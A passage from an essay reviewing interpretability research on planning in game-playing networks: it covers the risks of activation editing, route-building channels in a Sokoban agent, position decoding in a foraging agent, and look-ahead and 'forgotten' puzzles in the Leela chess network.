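This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can mislead when the edit activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs and happens to give the expected answer. The experiment would then support a mechanism that the network never uses. In a recurrent agent, copying the memory from one game into another could have this effect, because the agent may never have had that memory while looking at that board.

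Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an edit succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't otherwise use. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could respond to edits. A common precaution is to check that edited activations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its edits stayed within the normal range of size and direction. Liu and Chen used the distance to the nearest natural activations to pick out successful edits that relied on a hidden pathway. This measure did worse than guessing on one task for every model, and its AUROC never exceeded 0.62.

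Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edited computation while holding later neurons within their ranges on normal inputs, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified the misleading edits well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

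Ordinary edits to unmodified models seem to depend only rarely on neurons outside their usual ranges. At most 0.8% of the successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models did so. The clearest exception was a search for directions that would change Qwen2.5-7B's answer, excluding the main ones the model normally relies on. About 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity. An edit that a researcher optimised to produce a particular behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than one copied from another run.

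The risk for agents is probably greater when edits are strong. Häon and colleagues forced neurons to values as high as 20 in some simulations, and Soligo and colleagues deliberately used an extreme setting of −50. The random-neuron comparison partly checks the robot results, but it wouldn't detect a hidden pathway that only the chosen neurons activate.

### Parts that matter only in rare states

Patching and ablation results apply only to the kinds of input that researchers test. This is a particular problem for agents, because a part may have no effect for most of a game and then determine the outcome. Suppose a part controls the agent's response to a danger that appears in one step out of 500. If a researcher ablates it at 100 steps chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them includes the danger, in which case the part will appear to have no effect. Even with a much larger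 sample, ablating the part would change at most 0.2% of the agent's actions on average.

Testing a part on inputs where it is active helps, but may still miss its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features in a language model that both seemed to represent "green" and were active when someone asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature was connected to later features for the numerical colour codes used in software. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

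Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to predict which one in each group would change the model's answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), where guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.45 when it saw the text that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted, and 0.36 when it also saw which later features each one was connected to.

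## A planning procedure found in the weights of a Sokoban agent

The experiments described so far mostly connect one part of a network to one aspect of an agent's behaviour. Researchers have gone further with an agent that plays the puzzle Sokoban, working out most of the procedure it uses to find a route for a box. They read much of that procedure directly from the agent's weights.

### The puzzle and the network

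In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid, and the outermost squares are always wall.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that is very good at such puzzles. Most later work uses DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through them three times before each move, making nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run is called a *tick*. Each layer has 32 channels the size of the board and updates them with 3-by-3 filters, so detailed information travels only one square at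 a time, although a separate connection passes on a rough summary of the whole board. After the last tick, a small ordinary network turns the top layer's activations into a move and a value estimate.

The agent receives a reward of +10 for finishing a level, +1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. It also loses a small amount of reward at every step, 0.01 in Guez and colleagues' experiments and 0.1 for the agent whose weights other researchers later analysed. Training is model-free, as it was for the maze agent.

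### Better play with more time

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to whether such an agent plans. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning program almost perfectly, just because it has no explicit simulation. So they tested whether their agents could do what a planner should do well. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they raised the number of boxes from four to seven. They also forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The agents received no new information while they waited, but then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

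Planning would explain this improvement, but so would other processes. The agent's memory is empty when a level begins, and information about a distant wall may take time to reach the activations around a box. An agent that relies on many rules of thumb could therefore benefit from waiting without ever representing a sequence of moves.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million weights. Early in a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75% of these early circles. The researchers also replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it would have after circling, for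 30 steps or more. The circles apparently matter only because they give the agent more time to compute.

Extra thinking time helped most on levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, without those steps it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. This fits the idea that a plan was still forming when the agent started to push, but only the activations could show whether there was a plan.

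### Decoding a plan

Bush and colleagues looked for a planning procedure in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these plans influence its actions.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let each episode finish before labeling its positions.

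A probe reads only the 32 activations at one square in one layer and has 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be working out routes by itself. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could usually be right by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which counts all five answers equally and penalises both false alarms and misses. The probes did far better than baseline probes that read the board directly. Letting them read a 3-by-3 patch of activations hardly helped, so the network stores its prediction about a square at that square.

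The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the first route to appear was short but blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it would do afterwards. During the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point as the probes became accurate.

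To test whether the agent acts on these predictions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

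| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation for the agent's path was 38 percentage points across five sets of random directions. Some arbitrary disturbances are evidently enough to divert the agent from the short route. The probe directions were still clearly better at steering the agent, and at steering boxes in layer 3, but the evidence for boxes in layer 1 is weaker. The researchers tested each kind of path on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 handmade designs, and renewed the "never" edits at every step.

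Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on difficult levels from the standard collection. Changing the predicted direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time, and many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Changing the agent's own predicted direction worked 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser measure, compared with 90% or more in Bush and colleagues' handmade levels. This is probably because the agent's planned path matters only when it is walking freely, which the handmade levels tested in isolation. When the agent is pushing a box, the box's path determines the move.

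### Channels that hold the route

A probe shows that some combination of activations contains a plan, but not how the network produced it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the network from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them each held one part of the plan, so they didn't need probes.

| Kind of channel | Number | What it represents |
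|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move |
| Next action, over the whole grid | 4 | The same, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
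| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three kinds make up the 59 *path channels*. If the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice, a box-down channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel at the next two. In practice, many channels are displaced by a square or two relative to the board, and some represent a planned move with a negative activation.

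Each direction has several box channels, partly because plans for different times can conflict. Short-term channels mostly cover the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Two plans conflict if, for example, one box will cross a square moving right and another will cross it later moving down. A long-term channel holds the later push while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the plan for the second passes into the short-term "down" channel.

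### How the network builds a route

The network first has to turn a picture into the beginnings of a route. The layers that encode the picture contain no cut-offs, so they and the filters that follow can be multiplied together into a single filter:

A = W₃W₂W₁

W₁ and W₂ are the two encoding layers, and W₃ is the filter that passes their output to a path channel. The combined filter covers 9 by 9 squares and takes only the board's colours as input, so a researcher can see what it detects. The filters for a typical box-right channel activate a few squares at and to the right of a box, and a few squares to the left of a target. These squares are the first and last pieces of a possible route.

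Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, then lengthen the pieces. A forward kernel in a box-right channel copies activation from each square to the one on its right, where a box would be after a push to the right. A backward kernel copies it to the left.

In a row of six squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the box needs pushes from squares 1 through 5. If the picture activates squares 1 and 5, the first extension adds 2 and 4, and the second adds 3, completing the route. Extending the route only forward from the box would take four extensions. Turn kernels make corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the straight kernels, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

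These kernels encode where a box ends up after each kind of push, so they contain part of a model of the environment. The network learned them even though it was not explicitly trained to make such predictions.

On their own, the kernels would extend a route past the target and through walls. Signals from the picture and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at those squares. When a route reaches a dead end, the same kernels can then spread a negative value back along it, which removes the route.

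Taufeeque and colleagues observed the network backtracking on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could go straight up or turn. It went up, because the kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, then turned at a wall and soon ran into another. Negative activation spread from the second wall back along the failed branch until the other branch at the junction became active, and that branch led to the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept the failed branch and produced a plan that went through the wall.

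They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative square. Making the square positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the difference to short-term channels also using negative values for other purposes, including choosing between routes.

The network makes that choice through its short-term channels. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so a small lead grows. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.52 and "right" has 0.50, and each update raises the higher activation by half the gap between them and lowers the other by the same amount. The gap doubles with each update, growing from 0.02 to 0.64 after five. The network's filters are less regular than this, but they have the same winner-takes-all effect. The long-term channels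 don't suppress one another in this way, so conflicting plans for different times can coexist.

### One box, two equal routes

Suppose a box is above and to the left of its target, with nothing in the way. Pushing it down and then right takes as many pushes as pushing it right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed a case like this tick by tick.

By the second tick of the first move, the filters that process the picture have activated pieces of both routes, near the box and near the target. At the box's own square, the "down" and "right" channels are almost equally active. Over the next few ticks, the straight kernels lengthen all the pieces and the turn kernels join them at the corners. Negative values stop the pieces from growing past the target or into obstacles.

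On the last tick of the second move, "down" prevails over "right" at the box's square. This happens because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the "right" channels do, not because of anything in the level. The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of the "down" route, and the other route fades. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

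The network still has to turn the box's route into a move. To push a box down, the agent must be in the square above it, so one filter copies the box-down route into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the place where it must start pushing. Four more channels pick out the part of the plan at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole grid, where the final part of the network reads it. After the move, the new picture cancels the activation for the step the agent just took.

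### Testing the account

To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous activations of a group of channels to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current picture. The channels could still respond to the board, but they could no longer carry information from earlier moves. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which gave a reduction of 41.3%.

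This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of what the agent needs to remember. The other channels still matter, since they include the eight next-action channels, which the agent needs for every move but can recompute each time.

The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. They tested these edits on 10,000 positions, using the more lenient scoring from the 2024 study.

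| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, with 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, with 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are the least informative, because those channels come just before the output. The channels are only slightly better than the probe for boxes, where the uncertainty ranges overlap, but much better for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

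A more demanding test of the account is to use it to repair the agent. On boards much larger than those in training, routes fade after 10 to 15 squares, as one would expect if the extension kernels had only been trained to span a small board. The final part of the network accepts only 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a simple probe that reads the next move. They then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the layers' activations by a constant. This allowed the agent to solve a winding 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed to solve, with no further training.

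The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the more detailed appendix gives 1.2. According to the appendix, at 1.4 the plan for a 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The method is therefore sensitive to the constant's value. Scaling only the path channels' filters worked less well, which is a little surprising if those filters do most of the planning.

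The researchers also examined four networks they had trained from different random starting points. They automatically labelled a channel as a planning channel if it predicted future moves well enough, which gave 28 to 36 planning channels per network. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels. Suppression between directions also recurred, but more clearly in some networks than in others. The automatic labels matched the manual ones only moderately well on the original network, with an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels. Even so, the main parts of the procedure don't seem to be specific to one training run.

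### The missing cost of a step

The agent loses 0.1 in reward at each step. It generally chooses short routes, usually because the network finishes planning them first. The kernels extend every route at about the same speed, and the first route to connect a box to a target suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path activations don't encode the total penalty for each route, as they would if the agent compared penalties and gave longer routes weaker activations.

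If this explanation is right, the agent should choose a longer route over a shorter one when the longer route gets a head start. To test this, the researchers took a level with two routes to the target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and wrote all but two squares of each route into the agent's memory. The agent chose the longer route. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, it chose the shorter one.

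In ordinary levels, a race between routes would nearly always lead to the same choice as comparing their lengths, so watching the agent play would rarely show which method it uses. The agent may still represent path length elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the value head estimates the remaining length by counting active squares in the path channels, but they don't test this. They also describe the path activations as a kind of learned value function and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, which is a stronger claim than the mechanism alone can establish.

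It is also debatable whether the procedure is a search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent didn't do this, because they could find no value attached to each plan. The later work shows that the agent has competing routes and a way of choosing between them. But the activations that determine the choice reflect how well connected a route is and which kernels happen to be stronger, and they are at best a crude guide to the route's outcome. Bush and colleagues say the procedure resembles a parallel search from both ends, which seems about right.

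### How far the explanation reaches

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and the labels on the others are approximate. For the box channels, predictions based on the visible objects and future moves had an average correlation of about 0.66 with the real activations. With the visible objects alone, the correlation was 0.21, so including future moves improves the predictions a great deal, but much of the variation remains unexplained. The pictures of extension kernels are averages over many filters. Some individual filters match them, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two.

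The account also leaves out the cell state, a second set of memory grids that Bush and colleagues probed. Replacing its values with averages at the start of each step lowered performance by about 21%. This is a sizeable loss, though the agent failed completely when the researchers did the same to the main activations.

Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first to save walking, and nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

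Sokoban and the DRC are unusually well matched. The board and the network's channels are both grids, a push moves a box by one square, and a 3-by-3 filter reaches one square in each direction, so the channels are a natural place to represent a route. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of convolutional network on Sokoban, and in a DRC agent on a simplified version of Pac-Man, but the weight-level account covers only DRC(3,3) on Sokoban. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, earlier work from the same organisation, shows that a similar network can learn a different method, which is to block dead ends.

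Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested how much of this kind of analysis AI systems can do by themselves. They gave a team of six language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and Bush and colleagues' research question, without web access. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the team recovered 75.8% of them on average, compared with 6% to 19% for other automated research systems. The team was better at finding probes than at using them to change behaviour or explain how plans form, which are the steps that tell us most about how the agent decides. It also missed that routes grow from both ends. The models may have seen the original paper in training, which would make the task easier.

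### A forager with a less certain plan

The case for planning is much weaker when it rests mainly on decoding, as a study of a very different agent shows. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 world with food, lakes and predators. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it and earns more reward when its health, food, water and energy are above half. Its memory is a single recurrent layer of 512 units with no built-in correspondence to the map, so researchers can't look for a route on a grid of activations.

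The agents first explore in widening loops and later return fairly directly to places where they found food. Statistical models of their choices suggest that they favour recently visited places and avoid those where they met more predators. Linear decoders applied to the recurrent activations could estimate an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future with better than chance accuracy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this as evidence of memory and planning.

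The evidence for memory is fairly good, since agents without a recurrent layer did much worse and got trapped in small loops. The evidence for planning is less convincing, because an agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. For example, an agent 40 squares east of its starting point that tends to drift back towards the middle will probably be further west in 50 steps. A decoder could learn to predict this from the agent's current position alone.

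Unlike the Sokoban agents, these agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. In agents trained without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance. Those agents also did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns looked much the same, so the patterns don't seem to depend on the position code that the decoders read. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not edit the activations to send an agent to a different patch of food, an experiment that would show whether the decoded future positions influence where the agent goes.

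## Look-ahead in a chess network, and moves it finds but does not play

The evidence for look-ahead is stronger in a chess network than in the ForageWorld agents. Researchers have decoded one of the network's future moves, found where the network stores it, and cut the connection that carries it to the current decision. The network is also the clearest known case of an agent that finds a good move but plays a different one.

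### Leela's network without its search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network normally guides a search through possible continuations. The research in this section is mostly on the network alone, which takes in the board position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. A similar Leela network playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

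Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of word fragments. Each square has a list of 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. In each layer, 24 attention heads move information between squares, and a feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, which set how much information each square takes from every square. Layer numbers start at 0, so the last layer is layer 14.

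The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. This suggests that the network may also store information about a future move at that move's squares, much as the Sokoban agent's channels store a route at the squares along it.

This network learned from reward only indirectly. An earlier Leela network played games using search, and this one learned to predict the results of those searches. It also has a value head, which estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

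### A move two turns ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions where the right move depends on what happens later. They count each side's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate from h4. The first move gives away the knight, so it makes sense only because of the third.

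They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning line. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Activation patching requires a second version of each board. The researchers tried small changes, such as removing a pawn, and chose one that made Leela abandon the original move but hardly affected a smaller network, to single out subtle tactical differences that a simple rule of thumb would miss. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability.

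In early layers, the changed square mattered most, because nothing else differed yet. In late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the output is read from there. In the layers between, the most important square was the one where the *third* move lands. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to 37%.

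Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single attention entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads have attention patterns that match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, a rook head could pass on information about what a rook there would attack. To test this, Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with longer lines and cut the connections from the third move's square only in heads for the piece that makes that move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect.

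Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It gives each square y a score

score(y) = (Uh) · (Vh₁)

where h is the list of activations at square y, h₁ is the list at the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices learned by the probe. The square with the highest score is the prediction. At its best, after layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

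These experiments are good evidence that Leela's representation of a future move affects its choice of the present one, but they reveal less about the procedure than the Sokoban work does. Nobody has determined from Leela's weights how it computes the third move, and Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined moves further ahead. Patching the square where the fifth move lands had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move's square had low accuracy but still did better than one on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

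The results depended heavily on which squares the moves shared. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn captures the sacrificed knight. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out. Head 12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was more active in other lines.

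To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network assigned probabilities of about one half each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. We would expect this if the later consequences of both lines affect the choice.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a result compatible with this in BT4, a newer Leela network. They extracted features using methods related to sparse autoencoders and picked the 100 that most influenced each candidate move. The sets for the two most probable moves overlapped by only about 7%, so the network seems to evaluate its candidates largely separately.

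A network could produce many of these results with a large stock of learned patterns, each linking a tactical opportunity on the board to a good first move. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, head 12 seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3 or in moves 3 to 5, which points to something more general than memorised tactics.

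### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network's behavior is also interesting when it fails. They later expanded the study, and most of the results below come from the 2026 version.

Their method extends the *logit lens*, a language-model technique that shows what a network would output if it stopped early. To decode layer 6, they zeroed the contributions of layers 7 to 14 but kept those layers' rescaling steps. They then passed the activations for all 64 squares to the ordinary output head, which turned them into move probabilities. The decoder needs no extra training, so it can't learn to solve chess positions by itself.

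In one puzzle, Black wins by giving check with a knight on g3. White's pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6. These are the probabilities at several layers:

| Black's move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight check on g3 (correct) | 27% | 19% | 39% | 28% | 49% | 88% |
| Queen check on g1 | 23% | 49% | 22% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
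| Rook to h6 at once | 3% | 9% | 28% | 52% | 10% | 0% |

The queen check simply loses the queen, but it ranks first at layer 9. The correct move takes and loses first place several times before it finally stays there.

Despite such swings, later layers generally play better. Sandmann and colleagues had the decoded layers play each other in a tournament, which gave layer 5 a rating of 993, layer 11 a rating of 1117, layer 13 a rating of 1670 and the full network 2268. Most of the improvement comes in the last three layers.

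A decoded move is not necessarily one the network was about to play. Layer 6 normally passes its activations to layer 7 rather than to the output head, so the head may decode them with some error. When the researchers treated the constants in the skipped layers differently, the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and the main result hardly changed.

### The forgotten puzzles

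Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct first move is the most probable one at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the winning side's later moves once the correct first move has been played. This shows that the network can carry out the rest of the combination. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, 23,601 solved ones.

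They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. The square where the third move lands was unusually important in the middle layers. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching it lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than nearly all patches to random squares did. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, zeroing the single attention entry in head 12 reduced the correct move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

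In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network replaces it with a quiet move, meaning one that is not a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared the position after the correct move with the position after the network's preferred move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher. These evaluations come from running the network again on new boards, so they don't show that it had identified the correct move as better when it evaluated the puzzle position. In that original run, neither the policy nor the value head indicated that the position was winning, and the value head's average estimate was a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing. After the correct move, the estimated chance of winning rose to 75.6%.

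The value head's low estimate makes sense if it predicts the result of the moves that the policy is likely to play:

V(position) ≈ Σ π(move) × V(position after the move)

In forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and the value head estimates about a 76% chance of winning after it. The correct move therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected chance of winning. All the other moves together contribute about 10 points, for a total of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

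### An algorithm can run without deciding the move

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. In a forgotten puzzle, the look-ahead mechanism works normally, but the network does not play the move it supports. A researcher who had verified the mechanism on solved puzzles could therefore reasonably predict the wrong move.

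This conclusion requires that look-ahead produced the correct move at the intermediate layer, but the move could also have ranked first by luck. The decoded rankings differ greatly between layers, and in the puzzle in the table, eight different moves rank first at some stage. The moves decoded from the middle layers are generally weak and tend to be aggressive, as puzzle solutions usually are. With 15 readings before the output, some correct moves will rank first at some point without any look-ahead.

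The researchers addressed this with 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still in first place at layer 13, just before the last layer. Cutting the single look-ahead entry in head 12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the other entry that the head attended to most. Cutting the look-ahead entry together with the matching entry in a layer 13 head, which partly backs up the first head, raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

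These percentages are lower bounds, because the same information may reach the first move's square by other routes. Even at the lower bound, 29.9% of 2,068 is about 620 puzzles, and the control experiment would account for only about 120. The conclusion therefore holds for hundreds of positions. It is less certain for the full set of 8,648, especially the 56% in which the correct move had stopped being the top-ranked move by layer 13.

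Cutting the look-ahead makes the correct move even less probable, so the look-ahead does affect the output, though other influences outweigh it. The researchers' claim that the network computes the solution but "does not use it" is therefore also too strong. The change in the last layer is fairly modest too: the correct move's median probability falls from 26.2% at layer 13 to 15.9% in the output.

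This limits the conclusions a circuit analysis can support. Most ablation and patching experiments show that an algorithm affects a decision, but not that it settles the decision. To predict the move, a researcher also needs to know what else affects it and by how much. The Sokoban research went further, because editing the path channels usually changed the agent's move to the intended one.

### Did training ask for the wrong move?

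A simple explanation for the forgotten puzzles would be that the network learned what it was trained to do, which was to match the results of search rather than solve puzzles. If the search tends to choose quiet moves in these positions, then the last layers' preference for those moves is correct by the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from the training procedure on each forgotten puzzle. The search repeatedly follows the move with the highest

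Q + cP × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move so far, and P is the probability that the policy gives the move. N is the number of visits to all moves from the current position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a factor that grows slowly. At first, P largely determines which moves the search examines, but Q matters more as visits build up. Each move's share of the visits becomes the training target.

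On average, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. These positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the network would have learned to play the correct move. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was.

The same formula explains why the complete program rarely suffers from the problem. Once the search has tried the correct move, the value head evaluates the new position well, and Q rises. The researchers compared normal searches using the final layer's probabilities with searches using those from layer 13:

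| Positions examined | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, final layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the researchers chose the two sets. The table also shows that the last layer is useful overall. Without search, using layer 13 instead would solve about 3,780 forgotten puzzles but miss about 5,500 that the last layer solves.

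If we treat the complete program as the agent, its behaviour mostly follows the look-ahead after a few hundred evaluations. The gap between the algorithm and the behaviour appears when the network plays alone.

### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues propose that *safety priors* override the correct moves. By this they mean a learned tendency towards cautious play, which works in most positions but fails in these. To look for one, they measured how each layer's preferred moves would change properties of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. They took these properties from the handwritten scoring formula in Stockfish 8, which McGrath and colleagues had used for their AlphaZero probes. For a property c, a layer's preference is

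Σ π(move) × [c(after the move) − c(before)]

Suppose one move lowers the king's safety score by 30 and another raises it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of −18. With probabilities of 20% and 80%, the preference is +2. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

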